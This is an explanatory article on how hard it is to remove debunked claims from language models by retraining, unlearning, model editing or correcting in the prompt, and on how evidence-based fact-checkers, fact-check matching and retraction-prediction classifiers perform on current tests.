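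## Correcting a model after it has learned a false claim

Developers may discover that a claim is false only after they have trained a model on it, for example when a journal retracts a paper or a medical body replaces its guidance. If they try to correct the model, the obvious check is to ask the model about the claim again. Experiments on people suggest that this check can miss a lot, because a person can accept a correction and still reason from the original claim.

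### Continued influence in people

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave American students a report about a warehouse fire as a series of short messages. One group read that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet before the fire, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. A control group never read about the paint and gas. Both groups remembered the report about equally well, but the first group mentioned paint or gas more often when explaining the fire.

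A control group that never reads the false claim is needed because people might think of flammable materials anyway. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) write in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* that people who receive a correction usually refer to the false claim less than people who receive none, but more than people who never read the claim.

Johnson and Seifert found that an early correction worked no better than a late one, even though it gave readers less time to build on the false claim. The claim continued to influence readers after the correction when it explained the event, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing. Offering another plausible cause reduced this influence more than denying the first one.

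The effect is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Those who had read the false message gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on it, and the control group gave 15.8. An even split would give 15. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the original.

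How often people keep using a corrected claim also depends on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, 65 per cent of people who read a plain correction to the warehouse story acknowledged the correction but still used the false claim at least once, compared with 22 per cent for a story about a van crash. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about people's continued reliance on corrected misinformation reduced that reliance but did not eliminate it.

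To look for the same pattern in a model, researchers need to ask it about the corrected fact, give it a task that depends on that fact, and compare the results with those of a model that never learned the false claim.

### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, built a game for this purpose. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received the same text with the true capitals in the same places. None of the training text mentioned the game, which works as follows:

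1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital, the false one and six others. Each city has a code of seven binary digits, and any two codes differ in exactly four digits.
2. For each digit, the program asks the model whether the country's capital is one of the four cities with a 1 in that position. The model never sees the full board.
3. The program turns the seven answers into a code and picks the city with the closest match.

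The program can recover from one wrong answer. Its rule never changes, so two models can end up with different cities only if they gave different answers.

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country and then tested them. In direct comparisons, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital on only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for the control models.

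Part of this gap comes from the rules. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false capital can normally win only if the model favours it on at least three of those four. But the gap was already present in single answers. On questions that separated the two cities, the smallest misled model favoured the false capital on 42.4 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for its controls.

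The false training also caused errors with no obvious link to the false capital. Google's Gemma 2 9B was right on 61.7 per cent of boards, against 88.1 per cent for its control. It chose the false capital only 10.3 percentage points more often than the control did, and in most of the extra errors it chose another city.

A model could also answer the direct question correctly and still let the false claim affect its decisions. After half as many false statements, two small Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the larger model. In the smaller model, the true capital's average lead in these cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token, so the model only just passed the direct test.

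Whether the false claim affects a model's answer can depend on the steps the model takes to reach it. One misled model correctly gave Chile's currency as the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency, but when it had to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Only four questions met all the researchers' conditions for this comparison, too few to show how common the problem is.

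### Right answers, wrong decisions

The false claims did not fade when training continued on other text. Tian and Rizoiu trained misled models for another 2,048 steps on text that left out the affected countries. Answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In the main correction study, which used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the false statements had completely replaced the true ones. After correction, the misled models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of comparisons, but in the game they were right on only 10.8 per cent of boards, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from random choice. Control models that received the same correction were right on 88.4 per cent of boards.

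The details point to the misled models having lost the ability to answer the game's questions, rather than to continued influence. Before the correction, they had been right on 81.1 to 93.5 per cent of boards. Afterwards they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, when random choice would have produced about 103. They answered "true" to 50.1 per cent of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0 per cent of those where it was not. Even when both capitals led to the same answer, so that it made no difference which one the model believed in, the corrected models were right only 39.1 per cent of the time.

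To check that false training had contributed to the loss, Tian and Rizoiu compared correction with an equal amount of training on unrelated text. If C is game accuracy after correction and R is accuracy after the unrelated training, their measure is

(C − R for misled models) − (C − R for control models).

The difference was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs, so correction did much more harm to the misled models each time. The cause is unknown, but reversing a learned fact may require larger changes to a model than repeating it, and those changes may have damaged other abilities.

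The result may also be specific to this set-up. The researchers started with nine combinations of model and type of fact, and dropped six because the control models could not play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, further training damaged some of the controls as well. The main result therefore rests on one small model, with three runs on different sets of 11 countries.

A second study gave milder results. The researchers added the false statements to the text but kept 465 true statements about each capital. This mix is closer to how debunked claims appear in real training text, which often contains refutations too. After correction, both misled and control models preferred the true capital 98.8 per cent of the time. The misled models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent, and they did better than the controls in some runs and worse in others.

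The false statements still had an effect after the correction. When the researchers told the corrected models to assume the false capital, the misled ones chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the controls on 72. The false association was evidently easier to bring back in the misled models, although following such an instruction is not the same as believing the claim. A model like this might also be more likely to accept the false claim when a user insists on it, but the researchers did not test that.

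### A false number and a false story

Capitals are simple facts, whereas many debunked claims combine a figure with an explanation. Tian and Rizoiu therefore also studied a claim from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

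The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three training runs for each. They gave each trained model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings. The false claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Of those 15 answers, 13 were responses to the ten requests that didn't mention arson.

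The models trained on corrected posts had never seen the false ones, so the comparison measures how much it helps to correct text before training, which may be easier than correcting a model afterwards. Even then the correction was incomplete, since 18 of the 36 answers from these models gave a wrong number of charges, about as many as the 17 from models trained on the false posts.

Only seven of the 15 answers that claimed there had been arson arrests gave the false number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A developer who searched the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false stories.

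In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Each row below covers 12 answers.

| Number in training text | Wording in training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 5 |
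| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The model learned the story from the wording and the figure from the number. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few answers and only one family of claims, but the wording had the same effect in all three runs. A correction that replaced 183 with 24 but kept the word "arrested" would have left the false story almost unchanged.

A model could also repeat the false number less often without getting better at decisions that depended on it. With further training on the false posts, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but more replies gave 133, which is also far too high. Decisions based on whether more than 50 or more than 100 people had been charged were wrong 86 times out of 96, up from 78. The posts account for only some of these errors, because models trained on neutral text were wrong 68 times.

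### Unlearning

Instead of teaching a model the right answer, developers can try to make it forget the wrong one. This is called unlearning. They prepare a forget set of questions with the answers they want to remove, and a retain set of questions whose answers should survive. Training then lowers the sum

average of log p(a | q) over the forget set + λ × average of −log p(a | q) over the retain set,

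where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The first term falls as the unwanted answers become less probable, and the second falls as the wanted ones become more probable. The number λ sets how much retention counts. Without the second term, training could keep lowering the sum by pushing the unwanted answers towards zero probability, whatever this did to the rest of the model.

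In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) introduce SciUnlearn, a test of whether unlearning removes a claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. One part uses 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, a public text collection used to train the open OLMo models. For each claim, the researchers generated questions in several formats, such as multiple choice and true or false, and divided them into two sets. They applied unlearning with one set and tested the model on both.

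The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for OLMo 3 7B. In the first two rows, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the retracted paper. The method is Gradient Difference, which uses the formula above directly.

| Questions | Before | After unlearning with set 1 | After unlearning with set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted claims, set 1 | 87.9 | 44.6 | 54.9 |
| Retracted claims, set 2 | 84.6 | 78.5 | 44.1 |
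| Claims from papers that the retracted papers cite | 87.3 | 86.3 | 68.3 |
| Background from the retracted papers | 87.9 | 91.8 | 80.3 |

Unlearning with set 1 almost halved the score on those questions but barely changed scores on other questions about the same claims. A model in this state could seem to have unlearned a claim until somebody asked about it differently. The scores of around 44 per cent are closer to chance than they look, though, because many of the questions offer only two or four options, and a model that guessed might get a quarter to a half of those right.

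Forgetting carried over much better from set 2 to set 1, which complicates Paul and colleagues' conclusion that current methods mainly suppress surface patterns. But this run also did more damage to claims from the cited papers, which the model was supposed to keep. The weight on retention relative to forgetting also differed, at 3 in the first run and 1.25 in the second. The wider forgetting may therefore reflect weaker protection of all related material, without any more precise removal of the targeted claims.

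Another method had a stronger effect on Llama 3 8B. It cut the score on set 1 from 84.6 to 33.1 per cent and on set 2 from 76.2 to 12.8 per cent. However, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.8 to 51.1 per cent. The researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Even perfect unlearning would not teach a model that a claim has been debunked. A model that had forgotten everything about Wakefield's claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism could not repeat it, nor could it tell a worried parent that later studies had refuted it. Forgetting may be the aim for dangerous or private information, but a record of the refutation is more useful when users have already heard the claim.

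### Editing stored facts

Model editing aims to replace one fact by changing a small part of a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the most common approach. Suppose that a developer wants a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". (Darrieux was a French actress, and the test uses a false answer that the model is unlikely to have learned already.)

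The editor first finds the word and the layer where a change in the model's activity has the most effect on the answer. The word is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux". Let k be the activity that enters the layer at that word, and W the block of the model's numbers that transforms it. The editor searches for an output m that would make the model answer "English", then changes W by an amount Δ so that

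(W + Δ)k ≈ m.

It also tries to keep the outputs for a sample of other text the same.

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods of editing a model's knowledge. Models edited to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English did so, but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed on negated sentences like this, and models edited with any of them did much worse when they had to judge the new fact true or false. The researchers suspect that the edit only links the name to the new answer and largely ignores the words between them.

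In the reverse test, the researchers edited a model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", but it still tended to answer "English" when asked for her language. As with training on refutations, editing a model with "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" might strengthen the link between the vaccine and autism.

An edit should also change the facts that depend on the edited one and leave other facts unchanged. RippleEdits, a test that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, checks this. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists six criteria from RippleEdits. They are shown here with invented examples for an edit that moves a footballer to a new club.

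| Criterion | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The new club's squad includes him |
| Compositionality I | He now plays in the new club's league |
| Compositionality II | "The club of his daughter's father" is now the new club |
| Subject aliasing | The answer also changes when a question uses his nickname |
| Preservation | His earlier clubs remain among the clubs he has played for |
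| Relation specificity | His nationality stays the same |

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts connected to the edited one changed as they should have, but the edits also disturbed 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. These protected facts were close to the edited one, so the rate across all of a model's knowledge would presumably be much lower. Huang and colleagues then designed a method that plans changes to connected and protected facts together, and it improved both results by at least 7 per cent.

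The success rates reported in papers on model editing can also be too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests with ordinary question answering and concluded that those tests do not measure how well editing works in practice.

Many debunked claims don't fit this approach. An editor can replace French with English, but no single word can replace "autism" in "The MMR vaccine causes autism". The evidence refuted the claim without showing that the vaccine causes a different disorder.

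### Supplying the correction with the question

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put the correct information in the prompt. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu gave models trained on the false posts the correct distinction between charges and other legal action. None of the models' 12 answers then claimed there had been arson arrests, although three gave a wrong number of charges. In a small trial of the capitals game, a corrected model improved from 43 right out of 55 to all 55 when the prompt stated the true capital, but only to 44 when the prompt stated an irrelevant fact.

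Telling a model to look for errors works less well than supplying the facts. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used questions that models could answer correctly, then added misinformation to the prompt and told the models to correct it. They corrected only 48 per cent of it and still followed it 31 per cent of the time.

A correction in the prompt can also change an answer that should stay the same. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. Candidate B had priority, and every model chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority. In half of the cases B also had the highest score, so the models should still have chosen B.

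| After the priority is withdrawn | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with brief reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B is still the right answer | 46.7 | 74.5 |
| Another candidate is now right | 93.1 | 91.8 |

These models often gave up a conclusion that still had good support. This is almost the opposite of the continued influence seen in the warehouse experiments, where people kept using a claim after losing their reason for it. A model told of a retraction might also drop a result even if other groups have confirmed it.

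In cases where the answer should have stayed the same, asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only about 3 points across four tasks. Fine-tuning on the priority task raised it by 44.5 points on that task, but by only 2 to 6 points on the other three. Park and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the models had learned to weigh the remaining evidence or just how to handle this task.

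### Choosing a method

These studies suggest that each method changes something different, but none compared all four methods on the same claims, and most used small models.

| Method | What it changed | Main problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on true statements | Direct answers about the fact | Decisions could remain wrong or get worse |
| Unlearning | Answers to the questions used for unlearning | Other questions could still bring out the claim, or nearby knowledge suffered |
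| Editing | The completion of the edited sentence | Failures with negation, and damage to neighbouring facts |
| Correct information in the prompt | Answers, and decisions in one small trial | The model could drop conclusions that still had support |

For most debunked claims, supplying the correction with the question looks like the best first choice. The correction can include the date of the refutation and the reasons for it, developers can withdraw it if the claim's status changes again, and there is little risk of damaging the model's other abilities. But a system must recognise when a correction is relevant, which is hardest when a request assumes the false claim without stating it. Someone who asks for a forecast of autism diagnoses may never mention vaccines, so a search for relevant corrections could easily miss the one about MMR.

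Further training could in principle cover such cases, because the model would carry the correction into every task. However, the capitals study trained models only on true statements, without evidence or explanation of why the false ones were wrong. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts more deeply when they used varied documents that worked out a claim's consequences. Developers could try the same with refutations, and include the alternative explanations that helped people in the warehouse experiments. They would then need to test the model both on the claim itself and on decisions that depend on it.

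## Classifiers and automated fact-checkers

Unlike a chatbot, a classifier outputs a label, such as true or false, supported or refuted, or likely or unlikely to be retracted. Classifiers for claims have four main designs, which differ in their input. The input largely determines whether a refutation can affect the label.

| Input | How a refutation can affect the label |
|---|---|
| The style of a text | Only through the labels on similar texts in the training set |
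| The claim alone | Through the training labels and, if the classifier is built on a language model, through pretraining |
| The claim with evidence from a search | Also during the check itself, if somebody has published a refutation and the search finds it |
| The claim and a collection of published fact-checks | Directly, as the verdict of the matching fact-check |

Refuting a claim does not in itself change the claim's wording or the style of the posts that repeat it. A classifier that reads only the wording, or only the style, will therefore give the same label as before until somebody retrains it.

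Style classifiers can still do better than chance, as Namjoo and colleagues' classifier did on TruthfulQA, because false texts often share writing habits. But Wakefield's 1998 paper was sober and hedged, so a style classifier would probably have passed it, and might have flagged an angry post by a parent who was right about the MMR vaccine.

### High scores without evidence

The best-known example of a fact-checking system that could do well without evidence comes from FEVER, a dataset of claims that paid writers composed from Wikipedia. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted or not enough information, and a system is supposed to choose the label by reading sentences from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, on the claims and labels without the evidence. It chose the right label 61.7 per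 cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The leading system that read the evidence scored only about 8 percentage points higher than BERT.

The writers had made many of the false claims by altering true sentences, and tended to use the same few phrases to do it. The table gives the share of each phrase's occurrences that were in refuted claims.

| Phrase in the claim | Training set (%) | Development set (%) |
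|---|---|---|
| did not | 83 | 90 |
| yet to | 90 | 96 |
| refused to | 87 | 97 |
| failed to | 88 | 96 |
| only ever | 86 | 82 |

BERT might also have recognised some claims as false from its pretraining on Wikipedia. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained a different classifier twice, once with word embeddings learned from other text and once with random ones, which contain no information about the world. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent with learned embeddings and 54.1 per cent with random ones, so most of the success came from the phrases.

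They then built a balanced test set in which the claim alone gives nothing away. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence that describe the opposite state of affairs. Combining these gives four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He spent 13 seasons with the Lakers | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | The Giants were his only team | Refuted |
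| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | The Giants were his only team | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He spent 13 seasons with the Lakers | Supported |

Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a system that uses only the claim will be right half the time. BERT, trained with evidence, correctly labelled 86.2 per cent of ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3 per cent of the newly written pairs. Two other systems also fell below 60 per cent. The phrases may not explain the whole fall, because some of the new evidence is false. For example, a model that had learned which team Magic Johnson really played for might have used that instead of the evidence it was given.

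The researchers also gave more weight to training examples in which a telltale phrase appeared with a different label from its usual one, but this raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs to only 61.6 per cent. A year later, the best result listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) was 66.25 per cent. The weakness also appeared outside FEVER. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model trained on two collections of real claims did better with the claim alone than with the accompanying text, though in those collections that text was not proper evidence.

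All of this concerns older models, but it changed how researchers build tests. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) advised developers not to rely on FEVER alone and described VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two very similar passages, one supporting it and one contradicting it. Newer datasets also take their claims from published fact-checks instead of having people invent false ones.

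Datasets of real claims are skewed towards false ones because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. In AVerImaTeC, a 2025 dataset of claims that combine text and images, 95.3 per cent of the training claims and 78.1 per cent of the test claims are refuted. A system that always answered "refuted" would get 78.1 per cent of the test verdicts right. To keep such a system from scoring well, the organisers count a verdict only when the system also supplies good enough evidence.

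### Checking a claim against evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed 293 claims through an evidence-based checker to find out where it went wrong. Their system used Qwen 3.5, an open language model, in a version with 9 billion parameters. In its simplest form, it works in five steps:

1. It uses the claim as a search query.
2. It ranks passages in two lists, one by the words they share with the claim and the other by the similarity of their embeddings to the claim's.
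3. It merges the lists, reorders the best candidates with another model and keeps up to eight passages.
4. The language model reads the claim and the passages, marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, and gives a verdict.
5. A set of fixed rules checks the verdict. For example, a verdict of "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model marked as refuting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information".

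To merge the lists, the system gives each passage the score

Σ 1 / (60 + r),

where r is the passage's position in each list, counting from zero. A passage that is first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/60 + 1/69, or 0.0312. A passage that is third in both scores 2/62, or 0.0323, and so comes out ahead. The formula favours passages that do fairly well in both lists.

The researchers first gave the system small collections of passages that human annotators had already chosen as evidence, which made searching almost trivial. The language model received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The verdicts were still right for only 81.0 per cent of claims from FEVER, 74.2 per cent from a harder version called FEVER 2.0, and 65.0 per cent from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66 per cent on the AVeriTeC sample.

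One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The system found a sentence that contradicted this, and the model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". "Incapable of" is another phrase that was common in FEVER's refuted claims, so a classifier that had never seen the evidence might well have got the verdict right.

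The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave no definite verdict in 15 of these 33 cases, and the rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by six points. A developer who saw only the final answers might have concluded that the system needed a better search engine.

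When the researchers replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia, or with thousands of archived web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan its own searches and ask follow-up questions did not recover the lost accuracy. With the small collections, this approach took two to nine times as many calls to the model and produced no consistent gain.

The exact figures apply to one small model, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system. Given the same evidence, ten models from eight families, with up to 122 billion parameters, also abstained or had verdicts overturned. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a fact-checker, like a chatbot, can find a refutation and still fail to act on it.

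### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

Evidence-based checking depends on there being evidence to find. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that for most misinformation, no counter-evidence exists until a fact-checker writes it. Their example is the claim that producing the COVID-19 vaccine might kill 500,000 sharks. Reporters would probably have covered this if it were true, but since it was false, nobody had any reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill the sharks.

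The fact-checkers refuted the claim by working out why people believed it. The claim wrongly assumed that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. An automated search for the claim's words would not reveal this assumption, so a system could retrieve a page about squalene and have no way to tell that the page was relevant.

Glockner and colleagues read 100 articles by the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes to see how common such cases are. They set aside 25, mostly about scams or manipulated images, and sorted the rest by method.

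| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim directly | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on statements by experts | 1 |

Only the 20 claims in the second row, about 27 per cent, suit a system that searches for contradicting evidence. The sample is small and comes from two American sites, but the true share is unlikely to be close to 100 per cent.

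Glockner and colleagues found that automated systems had nevertheless scored well on real claims because the evidence they were given often included a fact-checker's verdict. MultiFC, a large dataset, supplies search results as evidence for each claim. For at least 69.7 per cent of its 16,244 false claims, these results included a fact-check of the same claim or a page repeating its verdict. The researchers trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results alone. Its score (macro-F1, explained below) was 59.7 when the results included the verdict and 22.1 when they did not.

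They also examined 100 false claims for which their automatic method had found no leak. Only 15 had refuting evidence that predated the fact-check, while 40 had supporting evidence. For 35 of those 40, the supporting evidence was itself misinformation. The other five claims had become true later. A system that relied on its search results would have been more likely to endorse these claims than to reject them.

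A leaked verdict invalidates a test of whether a system can judge new claims, because it gives the system the answer. If the test is meant to measure whether the system can recognise debunked claims, finding and using the published refutation is a fair way to pass. A score earned this way doesn't show that the system could refute a claim nobody has examined yet.

### Results on current tests

The organisers of recent competitions try to exclude fact-checks from the evidence, so these competitions mainly measure whether systems can refute claims without relying on existing fact-checks. AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. A system gets credit for a verdict only if its evidence also passes a threshold.

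| Competition | Best score (%) | Organisers' baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC 2024 | 63 | not given here |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | 33 | 20 |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 (text and images) | 55 | 11 |

The first figure comes from *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the second from *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), and the third from *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

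The fall from 63 to 33 does not mean that fact-checkers got worse, because the organisers changed how they score evidence. In 2025 they also required each system to check a claim in under a minute on a computer they provided (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). Under the old scoring rule, the 2025 winner would have scored 41 per cent, below the baseline's 50.

Systems score higher when they are judged only on their verdicts and not on their evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists verdict accuracies of 75.2 and 72.4 per cent for two leading systems on AVeriTeC's development set. The second, InFact, runs GPT-4o through six stages, from interpreting the claim to justifying the verdict. GPT-4o scored 53.2 per cent without these stages, so they helped a great deal.

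CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking competition, has several tasks, one of which is to verify claims that involve numbers or dates. The organisers score the verdicts on this task by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision P (the share of the system's uses of the label that are right) and recall R (the share of the claims with that label that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of ten teams scored 59.54 in English and the last 25.57. A system that called every claim false would also score 25.57, although it would be right 62 per cent of the time. The best team scored 96.15 in Arabic, where the only labels were true and false.

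The third label, "conflicting", seems to cause most of the difficulty. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, report F1 scores of about 88 for false claims and 70 to 72 for true ones, but only 13 to 18 for conflicting ones. Pavlíček and colleagues note a similar pattern in AVeriTeC 2025, where no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. Current fact-checkers are therefore much better at labelling a claim refuted than at recognising that it is contested. Such a system could easily have labelled the laboratory theory of COVID-19's origin false in 2021, when the question was open.

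CheckThat! 2026 also included a task in which systems wrote whole fact-checking articles. The organisers supplied the verdict and the evidence, so the task tested how well systems wrote and cited sources, not whether they could judge a claim. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) gives the winner's score as 0.546 out of 1, averaged over four measures.

Language models have improved a lot since most of these teams chose theirs, so the scores probably understate what a well-built system could do now.

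### Looking up earlier fact-checks

The most direct way to recognise a debunked claim is to look it up. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) puts this step before any search for new evidence, because people keep rewording and recirculating claims that fact-checkers have already refuted.

A matching system stores the claim, verdict and date from each published fact-check. When a new post comes in, the system compares it with every stored claim, usually by shared words or by the similarity of their embeddings, and ranks the closest ones. It then has to decide whether the top result is the same claim. If so, it can report who refuted the claim, when and why, which no classifier could determine from the claim alone.

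Mean reciprocal rank is a common measure of ranking quality. Struß and colleagues use it for a related task, finding the scientific paper that a post mentions but doesn't link to. Each query scores 1 if the right item is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and 0 if it is ranked lower. If the right fact-check is first for one post, second for another and missing from the top five for a third, the mean of these scores is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

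This measure covers only claims that have a matching fact-check. For a new claim, the correct result is no match, but a ranking always has a top item, so the system needs a similarity threshold below which it reports nothing. The invented posts below show why no threshold works well if similarity depends mostly on shared words. The stored claim is "The MMR vaccine causes autism", with the verdict "false".

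| New post | Words shared | Same claim? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| That triple jab is what's turning our kids autistic | Almost none | Yes | Missed |
| The MMR vaccine does not cause autism | Nearly all | No, the opposite | Matched, so a true claim gets the verdict "false" |
| The MMR vaccine causes hearing loss | Most | No, a different claim | Matched, so the post gets a verdict that nobody reached |

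Lowering the threshold to catch the first post would cause even more mistakes like the other two. Embeddings from a good language model handle slang better, and developers can have another model compare the new post with the closest few fact-checks. That model must detect a "not" or a changed diagnosis, which modern models can usually do. A test should still include negated and new claims, and measure how often the system wrongly finds a match as well as how often it finds the right one.

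A matching system can also return outdated verdicts. If it had stored an article from early 2020 that called the laboratory theory debunked, it would have kept returning that verdict after May 2021 unless somebody updated the entry, though it could have shown the article's date to warn the reader. Matching cannot help with claims that fact-checkers have not covered, including most obscure scientific ones.

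### Predicting retraction and fraud

For scientific papers, searching for a retraction notice is the equivalent of looking up a fact-check. Some researchers have instead trained classifiers to predict which papers journals will retract, so that editors can examine those papers more closely before publication.

In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) built such a system from an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They collected 12,192 biomedical papers, some of which journals had retracted. For each paper, the system reads the title, the abstract, and the names of the authors, their institutions and the journal. It also reads ratings of their reputation, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers based these ratings on citation counts and journal rankings. The system then gives a prediction with a written explanation.

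The system's F1 score for retracted papers averaged 76.2 over five test sets. Between 22 and 39 per cent of the papers in these sets were retracted, so flagging every paper would have averaged about 47. The score fell to 66.5 without the reputation ratings and other details that the system adds to the abstract. Much of this added information concerns who wrote the paper and where it appeared.

The researchers then looked for groups of papers with similar titles and abstracts that got different predictions depending on reputation. They found signs of bias linked to low-ranked journals for 1,011 of 2,192 papers (46.1 per cent), and none linked to high-ranked ones. This may be partly because low-ranked journals do publish bad papers more often, but it would still put a careful researcher at an unknown institution at a disadvantage. High-ranked journals also publish bad papers, as The Lancet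 did with Wakefield's.

Reducing the bias also reduced the system's accuracy. One version used two models to generate arguments for and against each paper and a third to make the decision. This cut detected cases of bias by 30.5 per cent, although bias linked to low-ranked authors and institutions increased, and it lowered F1 to 73.5. Giving the system related papers cut the cases by 81.5 per cent, but F1 dropped to 49.9, barely better than flagging everything.

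The explanations also need caution, because they can be coherent and relevant while having nothing to do with the actual retraction. To produce training examples, the researchers told a larger model which papers to argue against and instructed it to make a firm case for retracting them. The system therefore learned to write plausible criticism without learning the reasons that journals had given.

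*Retractions Revisited*, which appeared in October 2026, tested how well classifiers could identify fraudulent papers from their wording alone. It used matched pairs of fraudulent and genuine papers, so guessing would be right half the time. A classifier based on five signs of obscure writing, such as jargon and abstract language, was right 60.7 per cent of the time. One that counted the words and two-word phrases in each paper was right 75.6 per cent of the time. The fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, perhaps because people have less detail to report about experiments that never took place. They were also easier to read than the genuine ones, whereas an earlier study of about 250 fraudulent papers had found the opposite. A classifier trained on old papers may stop working if fraudsters' habits change or paper mills start using better writing tools.

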